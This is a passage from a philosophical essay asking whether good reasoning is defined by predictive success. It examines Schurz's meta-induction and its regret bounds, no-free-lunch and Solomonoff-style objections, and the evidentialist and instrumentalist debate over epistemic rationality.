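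The last step is false. If one rainy day is followed by two dry days, four rainy days, eight dry days, and so on, the share of rainy days swings forever between a third and about two thirds. It has no limit, but anyone who spots the doubling can predict every day correctly. There is also a problem when a limit exists, because infinitely many other rules find it too, including rules that give absurd forecasts for the first million days.

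Reichenbach replied that an inductive reasoner would notice a rival's success and expect it to continue. This idea is promising, but he did not show how the reasoner could then predict as well as the rival.

### Weighting methods by their records

Schurz's *meta-induction* builds on Reichenbach's thought by combining the predictions of the available methods, with weights that depend on each method's past success. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz 2023) presents it as a game played in rounds. In each round, every method in a pool makes a prediction between 0 and 1. The meta-inductivist sees these predictions and all the past records, then announces a weighted average of the predictions. Once the outcome is known, the methods and the meta-inductivist each incur a loss, such as the squared error, and the meta-inductivist adjusts the weights. The mathematics comes from prediction with expert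 advice, a branch of machine learning.

Suppose the pool contains *m* methods and *n* rounds have passed. A method whose losses so far add up to *L* has the weight

*e*^(−*ηL*), where *η* = √(8 ln *m* / (*n* + 1)).

Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights makes them add up to one. Each unit of loss shrinks a method's weight by the same factor, so a method that keeps doing badly soon has almost no influence.

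The two rain forecasters, Ruth and Owen, can form a pool in which they start with equal weights. After Monday, Ruth's loss is 0.04 and Owen's is 0.36. With *η* = 1.67, their weights become 0.94 and 0.55, which gives Ruth 63% of the total. For Tuesday, Ruth forecasts a 20% chance of rain and Owen forecasts 40%, so the meta-inductivist forecasts 0.63 × 20% + 0.37 × 40%, or about 27%.

| Day | Weather | Ruth's share of the weight | Weighted forecast | Squared error |
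|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | rain | 50% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Tuesday | dry | 63% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Wednesday | dry | 65% | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Thursday | rain | 49% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Friday | dry | 57% | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Average | | | | 0.18 |

Ruth's average loss was 0.16 and Owen's was 0.24. The meta-inductivist's *regret*, its extra average loss compared with the method that turned out best, was about 0.02.

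Copying whoever has the best record so far would be simpler and often works well, but it can fail completely. Suppose that one forecaster always says rain, another always says dry, and the weather always turns out the opposite of what the copier announces. The copier is wrong every day, although one of the two forecasters must be right at least half the time. Schurz gives the example of a stock-market bubble, where something similar can happen because a successful tip attracts so many buyers that the price rises too far and then crashes. A weighted average is safer because it can lie between the predictions, but Schurz notes that using the methods' plain success rates as weights is not good enough.

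### The guarantee

With the exponential weights above, the regret after *n* rounds is never more than

1.77 × √(ln *m* / *n*).

The result holds for a fixed, finite pool of methods that each make a prediction in every round. The meta-inductivist must have access to those predictions and to the methods' records, and must be free to predict averages. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and be *convex*, which means that the loss of an average of two predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. Squared error and absolute error both qualify. The result places no condition on the events, which can be random, regular, or chosen by an adversary who has seen the forecast.

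For ten methods and 1,000 rounds, ln 10 is 2.303. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 0.048, and multiplying by 1.77 gives 0.085. If the best of the ten has an average loss of 0.10, the meta-inductivist's is therefore at most 0.185. Getting the bound down to 0.01 would take about 72,000 rounds. Enlarging the pool costs surprisingly little, since even a million methods would raise the bound after 1,000 rounds only to 0.21. (*The Impact of Meta-Induction* gives 0.0023 for the case of ten methods, but that figure leaves out the square root and the factor of 1.77. It is the correct bound for a different score, the logarithmic loss, for which Sterkenburg derives a regret of at most ln *m* / *n*.)

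These are worst cases. For Ruth and Owen's five days the bound is 0.66, which is useless, while the actual regret was 0.02.

The theorem improves on Reichenbach because its proof is deductive and requires no assumptions about the future. But it does not guarantee good predictions. If every method in the pool is hopeless, so is the weighted average. Schurz accepts this and advises people to keep looking for better methods to add to the pool.

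### From methods back to events

Meta-induction is a rule for combining methods, whereas Hume asked about ordinary induction from events. Schurz connects the two by observing that inductive methods, including those of science, have so far predicted much better than astrology, soothsaying and their other rivals. Meta-induction favours methods with good records, so people are justified in continuing to favour inductive methods. Schurz argues that this reasoning is not circular, because the step from past record to future use rests on a theorem rather than on another induction.

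Sterkenburg points out that favouring a method is not the same as following it. Suppose science has 30% of the weight and gives some event a 90% chance, while nine rivals share the other 70% and all give it a 20% chance. The weighted forecast is 41%, far from science's 90%. When the methods disagree this much, the weighted forecast will be close to science's only if science's record is much better than its rivals'. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, a method whose average loss is 0.01 lower than each rival's holds about 30% of the weight. If its average loss is 0.05 lower, it holds 99%, and the weighted forecast is almost the same as its own. Whether science leads all its rivals by that much, across everything people want to predict, is an empirical question that nobody has settled by adding up losses.

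Sterkenburg also says that the argument can at most justify following science "for now". If clairvoyants began to outpredict scientists next year, the weights would shift towards the clairvoyants. He still considers this an important result, since people mostly want to know whether to rely on science today.

Meta-induction could justify today's scientific forecast without showing that the scientific method is itself rational, so it provides less than a success account needs. Similarly, someone who finds that a stopped clock agrees with a good one can trust what the stopped clock shows at that moment, but her reason for trusting it is the good clock.

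### A football contest

Schurz and Hertwig report a test with real forecasters, using data from a competition to predict the results of Australian Football League matches. The data cover 1,071 people and 1,514 matches from 2005 to 2012. A strategy called success-weighting, which averaged the available predictions and weighted them by each forecaster's past success, scored 0.579 per match. Copying the person with the best record so far scored 0.577, and the best individual scored 0.554.

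In calculating the individual's figure of 0.554, Schurz and Hertwig seem to have awarded half a point for every match without a tip. This person tipped only 39% of the 1,514 matches and averaged 0.640 on those, so the cognitive success formula, which multiplies the two, would give 0.25. The tipped matches, about 590 of them, account for 378 of the person's 839 points. The remaining 461 points come to almost exactly half a point for each of the 924 missed matches. The totals of the next four people fit the same rule.

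Scoring a missing tip as half a point is reasonable, because a tip of 50% earns the same under plain error unless the match is a tie. But it gives 0.5 to somebody who never tips, and it pulls the average of anyone who tips rarely towards 0.5. On the matches they did tip, the top five people averaged between 0.637 and 0.676, well above success-weighting's 0.579. They may have picked easier matches. Some may also have been lucky, since three of the five tipped fewer than 200 matches and there were over a thousand competitors. A fairer test would compare each person with success-weighting on the same matches.

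The contest shows that combining tips by record can work well in practice, but the theorem explains little of that success. For 1,071 methods and 1,514 rounds, the bound is 0.12, so even the weights the theorem requires would have guaranteed a score of only 0.434, which is worse than tipping 50% every time. The contest also may not have used those weights. Schurz and Hertwig say only that the weights reflected past success, and weighting by plain success rates carries no such guarantee.

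Monash University, which runs the competition, has a computer tipster that blends the other players' tips, weighting each by its player's score so far that season. The organisers describe this as slightly "cheating", because the program has access to everyone else's tips. Meta-induction also depends on access to other predictors' predictions.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert's *no-free-lunch theorem* seems to contradict all of this. In a simple case, a forecaster has seen some days of weather and gives rain a probability of *p* for the next day. It rains on that day in half of all the possible ways the weather could continue. Under plain error, the forecaster loses 1 − *p* if it rains and *p* if it doesn't, so the average loss is 1/2 whatever *p* is. The same is true on every other day, so induction does no better, averaged over all possible sequences, than counter-induction or saying 50%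 every time.

The two results are consistent, because the regret bound limits how far the meta-inductivist can fall behind the best method in any one sequence, whereas Wolpert's result is about an average over all sequences. But his result is still a problem for anyone who hopes to show, without assumptions, that induction will probably beat guessing.

Schurz replies that counting every sequence equally is itself an assumption, and that it makes learning impossible. On this assumption, the chance of rain after eight rainy days in a row is still 1/2. Treating every long-run frequency of rain as equally likely also sounds neutral, but it leads to Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of rain at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* rainy days out of *n*. After eight rainy days in a row, that is 9/10.

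Wolpert has answered that his theorem does not depend on treating sequences as equally likely, since one can also average over all the ways of assigning probabilities to them. Schurz seems right to respond that an even average over these assignments gives every sequence the same weight again. Still, the fact that an assumption makes learning impossible is no evidence that it is false. Meta-induction is attractive here because it requires no assumption about how likely the regular sequences are. It does well wherever some method in the pool does well, with a small regret elsewhere.

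The result also depends on how forecasts are scored. Under squared error, a forecaster who says 50% every day has an average loss of 0.25 over all sequences, and one who says 0% every day has an average loss of 0.5. The methods are then no longer equal, because cautious forecasts have a lower average loss.

### Methods missing from the pool

The regret bound assumes a fixed pool, but people keep inventing new methods. Sterkenburg argues that Schurz needs a guarantee that also covers these. Schurz has since proved one for growing pools, provided that the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. The original bound suggests why growth has to be limited. If the pool doubled in every round, ln *m* / *n* would stay at 0.69 and the bound at 1.47, which is more than the largest possible loss.

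A growing pool can also admit odd methods. One of them, modelled on an example by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, agrees with induction up to today and predicts the opposite from tomorrow onwards. Its record is as good as induction's, so it would have the same weight, and their predictions for tomorrow would cancel out. Schurz answers that nobody has ever used such a method, so it has no actual record. He has also proved that a meta-inductivist who tracks only the ordinary methods can do as well in the long run as any method that switches between them, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. That result applies only to the long run. Tomorrow's forecast still depends on the decision to leave the odd method out, and that decision cannot be based on the method's record.

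Putting every possible method in the pool would not avoid these choices, because no computer program could make use of such a pool. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that shows why. For any program that forecasts rain from past weather, we can construct a sequence of weather that it predicts badly. Each day, we run the program and let the weather be whichever outcome the program gives the lower probability (either one will do if it says 50%). The program then never gives more than 50% to what happens. Yet the sequence follows a rule that a computer can carry out, so a different program could predict it perfectly.

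Laplace's rule is an easy case. Before any observations, it gives rain a probability of 1/2, so we make the first day dry. It then gives rain 1/3, so we make the second day rainy. That returns the probability to 1/2, so we make the third day dry. The rule then gives rain 2/5, so we make the fourth day rainy. The result is the same easily predicted alternating weather on which the simple inductive rule failed.

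If the methods in a finite pool are all programs, then meta-induction's weighted average of them is also a program, and some sequence defeats it in the same way. The regret bound still holds, because the method that predicts this sequence perfectly is not in the pool.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that seems to cover every possibility. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) begins with a simpler version, which predicts with a weighted average of the forecasts of every forecasting program. Each program has a positive starting weight, the weights add up to no more than one, and Bayes's rule updates them as the outcomes come in. Logarithmic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. By this measure, the average's total extra loss compared with a program of starting weight *w* is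 never more than −log *w*, however long the sequence. For a starting weight of 1/1,024, that is 10 bits, as much as a forecaster loses by saying 50% ten times.

Putnam's argument implies, however, that no program can compute this average. One attempt to get round this problem is Solomonoff's approach, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin made rigorous. It uses a larger class of predictors, whose probabilities a program can approach from below, getting ever closer without our being able to tell how close it is. This larger class contains its own universal average. But making a forecast requires dividing the probability of "the past followed by rain" by the probability of the past, and Sterkenburg uses a second diagonal argument to prove that no program can approach the resulting forecasts from below. A program can produce approximations that eventually settle on the right forecast,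 but they may move away from it first.

Anyone who needs a forecast by a deadline must therefore stop the calculation by then. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary forecasting program, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

Sterkenburg finds little guidance in treating Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, as its admirers do, because Solomonoff's definition allows infinitely many versions of the predictor and any forecasting program counts as an approximation to one of them. He concludes that every usable learning method has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to infer some kinds of pattern from limited data and not others. He applies this to recent attempts to explain the success of neural networks by comparing their preference for simple patterns with that of Solomonoff's predictor. He thinks it is more useful to find out which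 patterns a given network favours and what sort of data that preference suits.

### Best of which methods, and by which score

If rational prediction means prediction that is optimal in Schurz's sense, then a villager whose only sources are an astrologer and a reader of tea leaves would be perfectly rational as long as she weighted the two by their track records. If that seems too generous, the definition could require her to look for better sources. But it would then have to specify how hard she should look and which methods she should have considered, and the theorem does not help with either question.

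The choice of score matters just as much. As long as it rains two days in five, Owen's 40% beats a constant 0% under squared error but loses to it under absolute error. If those two forecasts are pooled, the combined forecast therefore approaches 40% under squared error and 0% under absolute error, and each result is optimal under its own score. Requiring a strictly proper score would rule out absolute error, but the reason for requiring one is that forecasters should report what they believe, and a record of successful predictions could not establish that they should.

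Schurz's case for meta-induction also rests on a mathematical proof of the regret bound. He does not appeal to the bound's record in past contests, and no such record could prove it. A success account that relies on the theorem therefore has to accept proof as a good reason for belief before any predictions have been tested.

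## The rival view: rationality as answering to evidence

Someone who follows a valid proof has good reason to accept its conclusion before it has helped anyone predict anything. Opponents of the success account think that all good reasons for belief work this way. On their view, known as *evidentialism*, a belief is epistemically rational when the believer's evidence supports it, whatever happens later. If a historian dates a letter from its paper, ink and handwriting, and the letter turns out to be a skilled forgery, she was wrong about the date but reasoned well.

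The American philosopher Thomas Kelly made the most discussed recent argument for this view in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003). He argued against *epistemic instrumentalism*, which holds that evidence gives us reasons to believe things only because believing them serves our goals. Schurz and Hertwig rely on a similar idea when they recommend predictive success because it helps with almost any goal.

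### Evidence that nobody wanted

Kelly argues that a reason for belief need not come from a goal. If it had to, you would have a reason to believe something only if believing it would serve a goal of yours. But Kelly did not care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and none of his plans depended on it. If he stumbled on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he would still have a strong reason to believe it, just as strong as if he had gone looking for the answer.

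In Kelly's other example, he takes care not to find out how a film ends before he sees it. An instrumentalist might suspect that he was faintly curious about Russell, but that suspicion does not help here. If somebody tells him the ending anyway, believing it will spoil the film, and he would much rather have no opinion. Yet he has good reason to believe it, and his wish to be surprised does not weaken the evidence.

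Worsnip, in *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, points out that if the relevant goal were a very general one, such as having true beliefs about everything, it would give us reasons to investigate everything, including the number of unicycles in Mexico City. Hardly anyone has a serious reason to count them, but somebody who comes across strong evidence that there are 5,327 has a strong reason to believe it.

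Appealing to practical goals causes a different problem. Suppose you learn that you may soon lose your job. Believing this would help you start looking for another one, but it would also set off your anxiety disorder. If reasons for belief come from practical goals, both considerations seem to be reasons of the same kind, and Worsnip asks what would make only one of them epistemic.

The philosopher Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen has argued that evidence merely permits belief. Your evidence supports the claim that either grass is green or the moon is made of paper, but you were not at fault for having no opinion about it until now. On his view, a consideration that only permits a belief is not a reason for it, so the evidence gives you no reason for belief that instrumentalists need to explain. Worsnip replies that the example works because you had never considered the claim. Once Kelly has heard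 how the film ends and is wondering whether to believe it, he has to believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgement, and if his informant is reliable, only belief fits the evidence.

Müller and Díaz (2025), in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, tested whether others share Kelly's verdict on cases like Russell's handedness. In one of their stories, Romy has no interest in the 323rd entry in the Wichita telephone directory, but overhears two strangers settling a bet about it with the directory in hand. Participants first said whether they accepted the set-up, for example that Romy doesn't prefer a true belief about the entry to a false one. In the first survey, 109 of 189 people rejected at least one part of the set-up, as did 174 of 301 in the second. Over a third in each survey thought that the person in the story did prefer a true belief. Among those who accepted that she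 had good information and no interest or preference, most answers leaned towards the view that she ought to believe what she had heard.

These results give Kelly some support, but they also suggest that many people find it hard to imagine someone who is completely indifferent to the truth. The film example doesn't require them to imagine such a person, since plenty of people avoid spoilers, but the surveys didn't include a case like it.

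Instrumentalists often find it mysterious that evidence could give someone a reason without the help of a goal. Worsnip answers with the example of a tiger about to pounce. If tigers can smell fear, being afraid may only make an attack more likely, and so serve none of your goals. But the tiger's size and bared teeth are still good reasons to be afraid, because they make it worthy of fear. In the same way, he argues, evidence makes a claim worthy of belief. He adds that the instrumentalists' own basic principle, that you have a reason to believe a claim if believing it would further your goals, is no less mysterious.

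### Goals held in common

Michelle Dyke defends instrumentalism by appealing to the goals of the group rather than the individual. A community adopts standards of evidence because it wants accurate information. Those standards give its members reasons, so Kelly's own wishes about the film make no difference.

Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, develop a similar view. We depend on what other people tell us, and their word is more trustworthy if everyone follows the same rules when forming beliefs. Hannon and Woodard describe Alexei, who has strong evidence that his wife is having an affair but convinces himself that she is faithful, because he would otherwise treat her coldly and lose her. They accept that breaking the rules may benefit him, but on their account he is still bound by rules that serve the whole community.

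This plausibly explains why communities teach people to respect evidence and criticise those who don't, but it is less convincing as an account of what makes a belief reasonable. Suppose the members of a sect care above all about keeping faith in its founder, and one of them finds letters in which he admits to fraud. Ignoring the letters would serve the sect's goals, but they are still evidence against him. A defender can say that only a group's epistemic goals count, or that the member also belongs to a larger community that values the truth. But then the defender seems to be choosing which goals and which group count by whether they favour following the evidence.

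*Does Social Epistemic Instrumentalism Secure the Normative Authority of Epistemic Rationality?* (2025) examines whether collective goals can explain why epistemic norms seem to bind people unconditionally. Dyke (2024), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame*, argues that most forms of instrumentalism have trouble explaining why people sometimes deserve blame for what they believe. Failing to pursue one's own goals effectively is usually foolish, but it is not obvious why anyone else should blame a person for it. Shared goals may explain blame better, because a careless believer can let down the others who share them.

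Müller and Díaz also tested several instrumentalist replies. They asked participants in the second survey whether the person's social group valued beliefs in line with the available information, and the answers had no significant relation to whether participants thought she ought to believe. The best predictor of that judgment in both surveys was whether participants thought she should prefer to believe in line with the information. Müller and Díaz take this to favour instrumentalists who appeal to the goals people should have. However, they acknowledge that participants may have thought she should have this preference simply because one ought to follow the evidence, which is Kelly's view.

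### The usefulness of true beliefs

Hilary Kornblith replied in 1993 that you have a reason to want a mind that produces true beliefs, whether or not you care about truth for its own sake. Whatever your goals, you have to work out which actions will achieve them, and you will usually do this better with true beliefs. Even choosing a toaster requires accurate beliefs about what each one will do. This argument is very close to Schurz and Hertwig's.

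McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, separates two questions that this reply treats as one: why we should care about having beliefs that meet epistemic norms, and how a particular piece of evidence gives someone a reason to believe a particular thing. McGrath thinks Kornblith partly answers the first question but is less helpful with the second. Kornblith's answer to the first is also incomplete, because someone with true beliefs about toasters and oncoming cars, and flattering false ones about their own popularity, might be better off than someone whose mind always aimed at the truth.

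Mark Schroeder has suggested how even trivial errors might matter. A mistake about the number of Jupiter's moons could lead to further mistakes, until someone has trouble buying a pair of shoes. This is possible, but it seems a poor explanation of what is wrong with the original mistake. Hannon and Woodard imagine someone who decides, on no evidence, that Central Park contains 1,765,920 blades of grass. We can see at once that this belief is unreasonable, without tracing its practical effects. Willoughby (2023), in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism*, also rejects the idea that following epistemic norms is always useful.

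A more modest reply is that following the evidence is a useful general policy, and that this gives us a reason to follow it every time. Hannon and Woodard compare this to following a usually reliable map when you have good reason to think it will lead you astray. The map's general reliability is no reason to follow it then. If only the benefits of following the evidence matter, it is hard to see why Kelly should stick to the policy when he knows it will spoil the film for him.

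In a separate article, McGrath argues that instrumentalists explain poorly how people base beliefs on reasons. Someone who sees pouring rain, for example, believes because of the rain that the picnic will be cancelled. But on the instrumentalist view, having a reason requires a suitable goal as well as the evidence. An instrumentalist could reply that the goal is in the background, as a driver's destination is when she brakes at a red light. But Kelly would be just as convinced by the friend who told him the ending, and he has no such goal even in the background.

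Trade-offs raise another problem. Worsnip imagines an angel who will let you see the truth about everything else if you believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Believing this would serve almost any goal, including having true beliefs, so you have good reason to try to get yourself to believe it. But the belief would still be irrational. *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* presents such trade-offs as a general objection to deriving what we ought to believe from the value of being in certain cognitive states.

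The objection also applies to some success accounts. Suppose a forecaster normally gets 700 of 1,000 forecasts right. The angel offers to make 999 of them right if she believes the next hour will be dry, even though radar shows a storm approaching. Her total score would go up, but her belief about the next hour would be unreasonable. Reliabilists can avoid this result by judging each belief by the reliability of the method that produced it, ignoring the belief's effects on her other beliefs. Anyone who measures rationality by a thinker's overall success cannot make that reply.

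### The content of a norm and its authority

In *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Côté-Bouchard argues that many discussions confuse what epistemic norms require with why we should comply with them. He illustrates the distinction with two views of God's role in morality. On the first, God's commands are the content of morality, and we should obey them because doing so makes human lives go well. On the second, morality requires us to maximise happiness, and we should do so because God commands it, which makes God the source of morality's authority.

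An instrumentalist about content holds that being epistemically rational is a matter of taking the means to one's epistemic goals, such as believing the truth. An instrumentalist about authority holds that we have reason to be epistemically rational because it serves our goals, whether epistemic or not. One can accept either claim without the other.

Côté-Bouchard shows that two of the most popular replies to Kelly can help only with authority. The first reply, that true beliefs have practical uses, may explain why Kelly should want to be rational. But it does not give him the epistemic goal of knowing how the film ends, and without that goal, the instrumentalist about content has to say that it isn't epistemically rational for him to believe what he has heard. The second reply, which appeals to a general policy, does not give him that goal either.

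The success account defines good reasoning as predictive success, so it is a claim about what rationality is. A defender could retreat to a claim about rationality's authority, or why people should care about it. On this view, rationality means believing what the evidence supports, and people should care about it because it usually brings success. This combination is attractive, but it accepts the evidentialist's definition.

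Brössel, Eder and Huber (2014), in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, defend a version of instrumentalism about content that does not require anyone to have the goal. You have a financial reason to buy a lottery ticket if buying it maximises your expected gain, whether or not you want more money. It becomes an actual reason for you only if you have that goal. Likewise, they say, Kelly's friend gives him an epistemic reason to believe the ending, meaning a reason relative to the goal of believing the truth about it. They think that goal is the default for belief, as it is for assertion. This explains why it sounds absurd to say, "I have overwhelming evidence that it's true, but no reason to think it's true."

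Worsnip considers a view of this kind perhaps the best version of instrumentalism. He objects that we could just as easily define "counter-epistemic" reasons, which depend on the goal of believing what is false. Hearing how the film ends would then give Kelly a counter-epistemic reason to believe the opposite. If epistemic reasons have no more authority than counter-epistemic ones, it is hard to see why anyone should criticise him for ignoring them. This is a serious objection to a theory of why epistemic reasons have authority, but defining good reasoning may not require such a theory, just as we can say what makes a chess move good without showing that anyone ought to play chess.

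A success account can therefore avoid Kelly's argument by leaving goals out of its definition. On this version, reasoning is good when it leads to accurate beliefs or predictions, whether or not anyone cares about them, much as Ramsey judged habits by the truth they lead to. Kelly's film example doesn't count against this version, because believing a friend who has seen the film is a reliable way to learn how it ends. Evidentialists need cases in which bad reasoning leads to accurate beliefs or predictions, or good reasoning leads to inaccurate ones.

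### Success without good reasoning

Carter's *Epistemic Normativity is not Independent of our Goals* takes the instrumentalist side against Worsnip. In Worsnip's summary, Carter assesses beliefs much as one might assess basketball shots. A shot can go in, it can be skilful, and it can go in because it was skilful, whereas a fluke only goes in.

A guess can be right by luck. Suppose 1,024 people each predict ten tosses of a fair coin, and no two make the same predictions. There are exactly 1,024 possible sequences, so one person will get every toss right. That person will have reasoned no better than the person who gets every toss wrong. Reliabilists can explain this easily, because both people were guessing and guesses about a fair coin are right half the time.

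Reliabilists face a harder case when the method is reliable but the person has it by luck. In 1980 Laurence BonJour described Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he possesses it. Norman finds himself believing that the US president is in New York City, and he is right. BonJour thought the belief irrational, since from Norman's point of view it is no better than a hunch. Goldman replied that Norman should have reasoned that if he had such a power, he would surely have found some evidence of it, and that since he had found none, he apparently lacked it. This gives the right verdict, but it relies on what Norman's evidence supports. A reliabilist will say that reflecting on evidence matters only because doing so is reliable. Testing that answer requires a case where following the evidence is unreliable.

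### Good reasoning without success

Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen supplied such a case in 1983, which is now called the *new evil demon problem*. Descartes had imagined a demon who deceived him about everything, and asked what he could still know. In the new version, your twin has had the same experiences as you and draws the same conclusions from them, but a demon produces her experiences, and the tables and trees she believes in do not exist. Because her perception is unreliable, a simple form of reliabilism counts her beliefs as unjustified and yours as justified, although you both have the same information and have handled it in the same way.

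Accounts based on prediction handle this case surprisingly well. If the demon is consistent, your twin predicts what she will see and hear next as accurately as you do. When she expects the kettle to whistle, she hears a whistle. Anyone who scores only predictions about observations would rate her as highly as you. To make her a counterexample, the demon has to spoil her predictions too, by waiting for each forecast and arranging the opposite. She would soon notice the failures and lose confidence, so he also has to give her false memories of a good record. Each of her forecasts is then wrong, even though she trusts it for the same reasons you trust yours.

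In 1986 Goldman proposed judging methods by their reliability in *normal worlds*, meaning worlds that fit our most general beliefs about the actual world. Perception is reliable in normal worlds, so your twin's beliefs are justified even though it misleads her. But people's general beliefs can be foolish. If a community believed that tea leaves foretell the future, reading them would be reliable in the worlds that fit that belief. Goldman gave up the proposal, and in 1988 he said that the demon's victim is justified only in a weak sense, because her beliefs are badly formed but she is not to blame for them.

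Other reliabilists define normal conditions by a method's history. A fish lying on the deck of a boat can have gills in perfect order, because gills evolved for use in water. On this view, your twin's perception is also in good order, but the demon has put it in the wrong environment. This standard does not depend on anyone's judgement about evidence, which is an advantage for a success account. But suppose the demon created your twin yesterday, with copies of your memories. Her ways of forming beliefs would then have no such history, although she seems to reason as well as you do.

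The remaining option is to judge reasoning by its expected success. Suppose you and your twin are both 90% confident that there is a table in front of you, and the evidence supports that confidence. Your squared error is 0.01 and hers is 0.81, but the expected error is 0.09 for both of you, which explains why you seem to have reasoned equally well. The real chances in your twin's world would not give her an expected error of 0.09, because the demon makes sure that she is wrong. Only the probabilities that her evidence supports would, and using them brings back the evidentialist's standard.

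Evidentialists still have to explain what makes evidence support one conclusion rather than another. Brössel and colleagues recount that Kelly doubted anyone could explain this in the non-normative terms instrumentalists need, though he admitted he had not shown it to be impossible. On a success account, ink and paper support a date because such clues usually point to the right one. The demon's victim is a problem for that explanation, but evidentialists who treat support as basic do not explain support at all.

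### Considered judgement as the standard

The verdicts on Kelly's film, Norman and your twin are judgements about particular cases, and a defender of the success account may distrust them. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave such judgements a central role in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had reported that people make systematic mistakes about probability, and Cohen asked how anyone knows which answers are correct. He argued that rules of reasoning get their authority from ordinary people's intuitions about which inferences are acceptable, after some adjustment to make them consistent.

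Cohen concluded that people's basic competence in reasoning cannot fall short of the rules, because a psychological theory of that competence draws on the same intuitions as the rules do. He compared it to grammar, where it makes little sense to say that all native speakers of a language are wrong about which sentences are correct. He attributed people's mistakes to inattention, lack of training or misleading questions.

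The tidying follows a procedure that Nelson Goodman described in 1955 and John Rawls later called *reflective equilibrium*. We change a rule if it permits an inference we cannot accept, and we give up an inference we like if it breaks a rule we are not prepared to change, until our rules and our judgements about cases agree.

One of Cohen's own examples shows what can go wrong. You have either disease A or disease B, and A is nineteen times as common. They are equally fatal without treatment, and combining the treatments is dangerous. You test positive for B on a test that is right for 80% of patients with each disease. Cohen thought you should choose the treatment for B. He argued that A being much more common would matter to a hospital administrator, but a patient is concerned with his own case.

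Counting patients suggests that the treatment for A is the better choice. Out of 2,000 people in your position, 1,900 have A and 100 have B. The test reports B for 380 of those with A and 80 of those with B. If all 460 follow Cohen's advice, 80 get the right treatment, compared with 380 if they all choose the treatment for A. You are concerned with your own case, but unless you know something that sets you apart from the others, your chance of having A is 380 in 460, or about 83%. On this question, a measure of success is a better guide than Cohen's intuition.

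A defender of reflective equilibrium can accept this, because the count should make people revise their judgements. But reflective equilibrium doesn't require everyone to revise. In 1980 Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out that some people believe a roulette wheel is "due" for black after a run of reds, and might accept the general rule behind this belief even on reflection. Their rule and judgements would then agree, but both would be wrong. Requiring a *wide* equilibrium, which also takes in scientific theories and the track records of different methods, makes it harder for bad rules to survive, but it also gives facts about success a large part in deciding which rules to keep.

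Schurz and Hertwig object that it is circular to justify rules of reasoning by intuitions about reasoning. People's intuitions about which inferences are sound come largely from how they already reason, so their habits, good or bad, will tend to count as sound under rules based on those intuitions.

Their gambler, who keeps betting at even odds on a six, shows why coherence does not correct such habits. At a dollar a bet, she loses about 67 cents a roll on average, so $100 will last her about 150 rolls. If she is certain that each roll independently has a one-half chance of showing a six, she will see each loss as bad luck, and the laws of probability will never require her to change her mind.

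The gambler is a problem for anyone who thinks coherence is enough for rationality, but not for Kelly. An evidentialist can call the gambler irrational as firmly as Schurz and Hertwig do, because a fair six-sided die and a long record of rolls are strong evidence against her opinion.

Schurz and Hertwig's use of the example also raises a question about their method. The gambler loses her money, but that alone does not show that she is irrational, since people who insure their houses also lose money on average, and many of them are being sensible. A reader who concludes that she is irrational is therefore making a judgement about a case. If that judgement is evidence of what rationality is, then the judgement about the demon's victim should count too.

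Schurz and Hertwig could reply that the gambler is only an illustration, and that their argument rests on their moral premise about helping people attain their goals. That would avoid the circle, but the premise is still a considered judgement, as is the step from it to a definition of rationality, and no record of successful predictions supports either. They can fairly claim that once people have agreed on what to score, they can use the scores to correct many of their other judgements, as counting the patients corrects Cohen's.

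## The objection from pure mathematics

Counting patients can correct a judgement about treatment because each patient either has the disease or does not. Pure mathematics often offers nothing similar to count. In 1891, for example, the German mathematician Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members, even if the set is infinite. Suppose somebody claims to have assigned each member of a set one of the set's subsets, without leaving out any subset. Consider the subset that contains exactly the members that do not belong to their assigned subsets. If the claim is true, this subset is assigned to some member, *m*. If *m* belongs to the subset, then it belongs to its assigned subset, so the subset should not contain it. If *m* does not belong to the subset, then it meets the condition for belonging. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the claim is false.

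If we start from the whole numbers, Cantor's theorem gives a larger infinity, then a larger one still, and so on without end. Scientists work with the first few of these infinities and have no use for the hundredth, but Cantor's reasoning is just as good there. Opponents of the success account can turn this into an argument:

1. Some mathematical reasoning, such as Cantor's about the hundredth infinity, is plainly good.
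2. This reasoning predicts no observation, and it serves no science that does.
3. If predictive success defined good reasoning, then reasoning that neither makes nor serves a successful prediction would not be good.

It follows that predictive success does not define good reasoning.

A defender has to reject at least one premise. A defender who regards the hundredth infinity as a mere game rejects premise 1, or at least takes it less seriously. They can reject premise 2 by arguing that science relies on pure mathematics, or may come to rely on it, or by counting a mathematician's numerical checks of a conjecture as predictions. They can reject premise 3 by arguing that a valid proof succeeds simply by leading from truths to truths, because success then doesn't have to involve prediction.

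### Mathematics as part of science

The best-known attempt to connect mathematics with prediction is the *indispensability argument*, which philosophers usually credit to Quine and Hilary Putnam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* gives it two premises. We ought to believe in all the things that our best scientific theories cannot do without, and in nothing else. Those theories cannot do without mathematical objects such as numbers, sets and functions. We therefore ought to believe in mathematical objects. (Putnam later rejected key elements of this version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics*.)

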